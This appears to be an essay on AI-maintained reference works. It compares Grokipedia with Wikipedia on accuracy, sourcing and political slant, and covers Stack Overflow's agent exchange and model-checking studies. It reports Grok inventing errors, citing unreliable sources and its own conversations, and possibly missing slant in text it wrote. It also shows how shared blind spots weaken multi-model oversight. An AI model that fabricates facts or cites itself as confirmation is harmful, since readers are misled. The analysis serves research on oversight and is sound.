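Much of Grokipedia's accuracy comes from Wikipedia. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* reported that more than half of Grokipedia's articles largely followed Wikipedia's, some of them word for word. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 pairs of articles and classified 34% as highly similar. The figures differ partly because the two analyses used different samples and measures of similarity.

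Grokipedia's problems are concentrated where Grok changed Wikipedia's wording. PolitiFact found that the new material often had no reference, had one that did not support it, or was misleading or opinionated. Larry Sanger, the Wikipedia co-founder whom its editors have since banned, reviewed the first version in *Grokipedia: a first look*. He traced several errors to bad sources and noted that Grok did not weigh conflicting sources as a person would.

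Grokipedia also cites weaker sources. DiResta, in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, reports that 85.3% of its articles on controversial subjects cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% on Wikipedia. Nearly 22% of articles relied on sources that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia. Wikipedia naturally does better by its own editors' standards, but Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, also used a more general measure of quality and found that Grokipedia cites sources across the whole quality range.

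Adair, a journalism professor, is the subject of biographies on both Grokipedia and Wikipedia, and checked both for errors. Grokipedia's 5,600-word biography was labeled "fact-checked by Grok" but contained 32 errors, about one every 175 words. Grok seemed to have made up only seven of them. A second Grokipedia article combined Adair's career with that of a baseball player of the same name. Wikipedia's 700-word biography had no errors, but it dwelt on minor events and contained no criticism of Adair's work. The check was thorough but covered only one subject, so Grokipedia's average error rate could be quite different.

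Saeed and Razniewski (2026) covered many more articles in *LLMpedia*. They took 1,000 of the most-edited subjects on Wikipedia, had OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini write an article on each from memory, and compared the results with Grokipedia's. Another model extracted up to ten claims from each article and checked them against Wikipedia and other selected sites. The evidence supported 86.0% of the claims in the articles written from memory and 79.1% of those in Grokipedia's. The other 21% of Grokipedia's claims include any that the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted. Some of these may be true, because Grokipedia adds material from elsewhere on the web that may be missing from the sites used for checking.

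Comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia can't show how well Grokipedia would do without Wikipedia. If Wikipedia's volunteers stopped working, Grok would have to find and evaluate sources itself, which is the part of the job it has done worst.

### Political slant

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A language model estimated, for each sentence, how likely its author was to support conservatives or liberals. By this measure, Grokipedia's biography was more conservative than Wikipedia's for nine in ten Republicans but only about half of Democrats.

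For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the team could also use a score based on their votes, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The difference between the two sites fits a straight line:

shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A politician with a score of 0.5 gets a shift of 0.18 to the right, and one with a score of −0.5 gets a shift of 0.05 to the left. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, close to the middle of the Democratic Party, which is why its members split about evenly between left and right shifts. So Grokipedia leans somewhat to the right overall, but it also exaggerates the differences between politicians. The pattern was almost the same in February and November, before and after the mass rewrite and the halt.

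Koch and Posztos found no sign that Grok favoured candidates Musk had backed. The biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent heavily shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races where it had not spent money. The difference is well within the margin of error. A larger uncertainty is that the language model cannot distinguish an author who shares a politician's views from one who describes them at length.

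*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 members of governments around the world. Four AI models judged each article against a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. All four, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia. Grokipedia was especially favorable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia to socially liberal ones.

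### Stack Overflow for Agents

A wrong sentence in an encyclopedia can go unnoticed for years, but a programmer can often find out whether a fix works by running it. This makes programming an easier subject for models to maintain. In June 2026 Stack Overflow opened a trial version of an exchange where AI coding agents share solutions that would otherwise stay in private chats. Stack Overflow (2026) describes the process in its launch announcement:

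1. An agent searches the exchange before it tries to solve a problem.
2. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post about what failed and what worked. It can also post an unsolved question or a reusable design.
3. The site's instructions tell the agent to show the draft to the person it works for before publishing.
4. Other agents and developers try the solution and report whether it worked, what they changed and under what conditions.

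Users earn reputation by testing solutions instead of posting them, which is sensible because testing is now scarcer. Each agent is also tied to its owner's Stack Overflow account, so bad posts by the agent hurt the owner's reputation.

The safeguards have gaps. An agent's owner may approve a draft without reading it, just as some people submit AI-written code that they don't understand. Running the code reveals only the problems that the agent's tests cover. If a fix makes a login page work but lets attackers in, a hundred agents could all report success.

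Stack Overflow's users were unenthusiastic. Velosa reports in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents* that the announcement stood at −48 votes on the site's policy forum. The OpenAI deal had scored far worse two years earlier, at −1,065, but the site had many more active users then. The exchange was still a trial in October 2026. Its launch announcement has no data on how often the solutions are correct, so the exchange is better evidence of how such a commons could be organised than of how well one works.

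Mozilla's AI company, Mozilla.ai, has launched a competitor called *cq exchange*, where agents can store what they learn either privately or in a public commons.

### Tests of models on maintenance work

Researchers have also tested models on particular jobs that Wikipedia's editors do.

Models can help editors find articles that contradict each other, which is difficult for people alone because nobody can remember seven million articles. In 2025 Sina Semnani and colleagues at Stanford University built a tool that searches Wikipedia for facts that conflict with a given statement. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact in it. Experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions with the tool than without it in the same amount of time. Fully automatic systems did less well. Given one contradicted fact and one consistent fact, the best system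 picked out the contradicted one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Another job is checking citations. In 2023 Fabio Petroni and colleagues tested a system that looked for Wikipedia references that did not support the text and suggested replacements. Among the 10% of citations the system rated most doubtful, people preferred its suggestion to the original 70% of the time. In many of the other cases, replacing the reference without asking anyone would have made the citation worse.

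Models have had more trouble with the neutrality policy. In 2024 Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether models could identify Wikipedia sentences that editors had marked as biased. The models classified 64% of sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked to rewrite biased sentences, they removed 79% of the words that editors had removed, but they also made many changes that editors had not. Even so, 70% of the time, paid reviewers judged the models' versions more neutral than the editors' versions, so the models may have departed more from Wikipedia's customs than from ordinary readers' idea of neutrality.

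Newer models still differ in how strictly they judge neutrality. In the 2026 study by Vlahos and colleagues, DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles as neutral and Anthropic's Claude only 25%. If Wikipedia used such a model to put warnings on biased articles, DeepSeek's would flag about 370 of the study's 2,788 articles and Claude about 2,090, so whoever chose the model would in effect decide how strict the policy was. The wording of the instructions mattered much less. When the team removed the definition of neutrality from a sample of the tests, the models gave the same rating 86% of the time.

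### Wales's objection

In June 2026 Jimmy Wales ruled out letting AI edit Wikipedia's articles (AFP, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, 2026). He objects that even newer models still make things up, most often on obscure subjects (interview with Sen and Strumpf, Bloomberg, 2026).

Saeed and Razniewski's main experiment bears on both points. They had gpt-5-mini write about a million articles from memory, starting with one on the engineer Vannevar Bush and then covering the subjects that each article linked to. Where Wikipedia had an article on the same subject, it supported 68.4% of the claims checked, contradicted 1.2% and did not settle 30.5%. Two measures of accuracy then give very different results:

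supported ÷ (supported + contradicted) = 68.4 ÷ 69.6 ≈ 98%

supported ÷ all claims = 68.4%

The first figure suggests that the model was rarely wrong, but the second suggests that nearly a third of its claims would be hard to confirm. The second measure is closer to Wikipedia's rules, which require a published source for anything readers might challenge. On subjects that Wikipedia does not cover, other selected websites supported only 57.6% of the claims. This fits Wales's view that models do worse on obscure subjects, but it may also mean that less evidence about them is online.

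gpt-5-mini is a small model from 2025, and it could not look anything up. Current models are much stronger and can search the web as they write. Even so, they still usually fail to match particular claims to particular sources, as Wiki Education has found. Wales's objection to AI-written articles therefore still holds, though for a narrower reason than invented facts.

The case against using AI as a checker is weaker. Of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scan of curl, 41 identified something worth fixing. Adair thinks Wikipedia could use AI to find missing information and balance one-sided articles, with editors deciding which suggestions to accept. A mistake by the AI would then waste a few minutes of an editor's time instead of misleading readers until someone noticed it.

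### Shared blind spots

If one model misses too many errors, an operator could have several models check each article. This helps less if the models miss the same errors.

Suppose, as an illustration, that each reviewer misses 40% of errors. If the misses are independent, five reviewers together miss 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Now suppose that 10% of errors are invisible to all the reviewers, perhaps because they learned from the same mistaken web pages. Each still misses 40% overall, so each misses a third of the other 90%. Together, five reviewers miss

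0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.104

or about 10%, ten times as many as before.

| Reviewers | Missed if all misses are independent | Missed if 10% of errors are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10.0% |

In the second case, adding more model reviewers soon becomes almost useless. A sixth model would lower the share of missed errors from 10.4% to 10.1%, but a person who also misses 40% of errors and doesn't share the models' blind spot would lower it to about 4%. So a few people can add a lot to a system in which models do nearly all the checking, if they review articles the models have passed as well as those flagged.

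Nobody knows how large the shared blind spot of current models is. Vlahos and colleagues found one possible sign. Grok rated Grokipedia as only slightly more biased than Wikipedia (a difference of 0.041 on their scale), while Claude's ratings showed a much larger difference (0.239). A model may be poor at detecting slant in text that it wrote. But Grok rated most articles on both sites as neutral, which also left less room for a difference.

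Wikipedia's editors share blind spots too. Vlahos and colleagues cite research that attributes some of Wikipedia's bias to its editors' similar backgrounds, since many are young, white, Western men. Models and people probably miss partly different errors, which is a better argument for combining them than any claim that either is more accurate.

### Circular sourcing

Checking a claim against several sources works only if the sources are independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three websites are each wrong about a certain kind of fact 20% of the time. If they researched the fact separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two of them copied the third, that chance is 20%, although a reader still sees three sources that agree.

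Wikipedia had circular sourcing long before AI. A journalist would copy an unsourced claim from an article, and an editor would later cite the journalist as proof. AI makes such loops faster and harder to trace. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia sometimes cited conversations with Grok as sources, so the model was in effect citing itself. A longer loop might begin when a chatbot repeats a mistake from Grokipedia. An AI-generated news site could publish the chatbot's answer, and Grok could then cite that site as confirmation. Wikipedia could become part of such a loop too, since its French edition already cites thousands of pages from largely AI-generated sites.

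The first steps of this loop are already common. In an analysis published in March 2026, the marketing-software company Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, DiResta and Robertson report. Most were in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, with fewer in Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many. During the halt, chatbots could repeat outdated Grokipedia articles to people who had never heard of the site.

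Editors can break a loop by tracing a claim back to a document that does not depend on any of the others, such as a birth certificate, a court ruling or an interview. Models can do some of this too, but only with documents they can access. Open editing histories also help. On Wikipedia, anyone can find when a claim first appeared and check whether its supposed source was published later. On Grokipedia, the relabeled log makes this much harder.

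### Accuracy, procedure and a say

People may accept a reference work as an authority because it is usually right, because it reaches its decisions fairly, or because those affected have a say in them. These are separate qualities, and a commons can have one without the others:

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Stack Overflow for Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate results | Generally good, with gaps and some slant | Weaker where it departs from Wikipedia | Not yet known |
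| Fair procedure | Public histories, written policies and appeals to other editors | Grok decides; the public log is unreliable | Public votes and test reports |
| A say for those affected | Almost anyone can edit, and editors write the content rules | Readers can suggest changes to articles but not to the rules | Users can vote and comment, but the company sets the rules |

In a 2014 YouGov poll, more than 60% of British adults trusted Wikipedia's authors to tell the truth, slightly more than trusted the BBC's journalists. By comparison, 33% of developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey trusted the accuracy of AI tools, and 46% distrusted it. The surveys asked different people different questions 11 years apart, so they are only a rough guide to how the public would compare an encyclopedia written by people with one written by AI.

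Usage data is a poor substitute for a survey, since 79% of the developers in the 2025 survey used AI tools. Estimates of Grokipedia's readership are also hard to reconcile. Similarweb estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, according to DiResta and Robertson, but the site's own counter showed more than 83 million views of Barack Obama's biography alone since launch. The counter probably includes a lot of automated traffic.

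### Would accuracy be enough?

Developers are willing to use tools they distrust, which supports the view that people would accept a sufficiently accurate AI encyclopedia no matter how it was run. Most Wikipedia readers have never opened a talk page. They use the site because it is free, quick and usually right, and they might switch to anything that did better on those counts. Wikipedia became popular while many teachers were warning students not to trust it. Quillette's *AI and the Wiki Wars* (2026) argues that Wikipedia's "knowledge monopoly" is unprepared for the threat from Grokipedia. An AI encyclopedia could also cover far more subjects than volunteers can, and update them all every day.

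The opposing view is that readers need an open procedure even if they never take part in it. Ryan McGrady, who studied Wikipedia's blocks, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project". *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* (McGrady, 2025) describes it as a return to an older system in which those at the top decide what counts as knowledge. *Grokipedia falls flat but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia* (Gildersleve, 2025) notes that Grokipedia lacks many of the features that let people interact with Wikipedia. Mohammadi and Yasseri argue that Wikipedia's openness lets people see and challenge its biases, while those of an AI encyclopedia may stay hidden inside the model.

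This disagreement is partly about how anyone would know whether an encyclopedia is accurate. Readers can't check most of its claims, so they have to rely on other people having checked them. Researchers discovered Grokipedia's halt only because part of its record was public. The Tow Center's figures came from a live feed of edits that has since disappeared. Without such records, an encyclopedia could become less accurate for a long time before its reputation suffered.

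Fact-checking also can't settle every editorial question. In 2019 Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. Wikipedia's biography of him states this plainly, while Grokipedia's version of the sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", as Koch and Posztos point out. Both sentences are true, so someone has to judge whether the extra words belong there. People who dislike the decision are more likely to accept it if they had a chance to argue.

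Finally, people whose biographies are wrong need somewhere to complain. The first Grokipedia entry on DiResta falsely stated that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. Even an encyclopedia that is right 99.9% of the time would be wrong about many people.

The argument for open procedure is much stronger for an encyclopedia than for a collection of software fixes. A programmer whose code works has little reason to care who approved it, at least until a hidden security hole turns up. Accuracy will probably attract users in both cases, as its supporters argue. But popularity could make the lack of open procedure more serious, because more people would depend on decisions they couldn't challenge.

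Wikipedia's procedures fall short of the ideal too. A few dozen people decided its AI policy, and newcomers often find the rules hard to follow. But an editor who loses an argument can read the reasons for the decision, try again later, or leave and take a copy of the encyclopedia.

A model-maintained commons could offer much of this. Its operator could keep a complete public history, let users restore earlier versions, publish the model's instructions and appoint people to hear appeals. Korean Wikipedia's WikiVault already tags its AI-assisted edits so others can examine them. Hearing appeals would take the most labor. Suppose one in 1,000 of Grokipedia's six million articles led to an appeal each month, and each appeal took a person half an hour. That would be 3,000 hours of work a month, or about 20 people working full time. That is far fewer than Wikipedia's 273,000 editors, but those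 20 people would have the final word on every disputed article, so users would need some way to choose or remove them.
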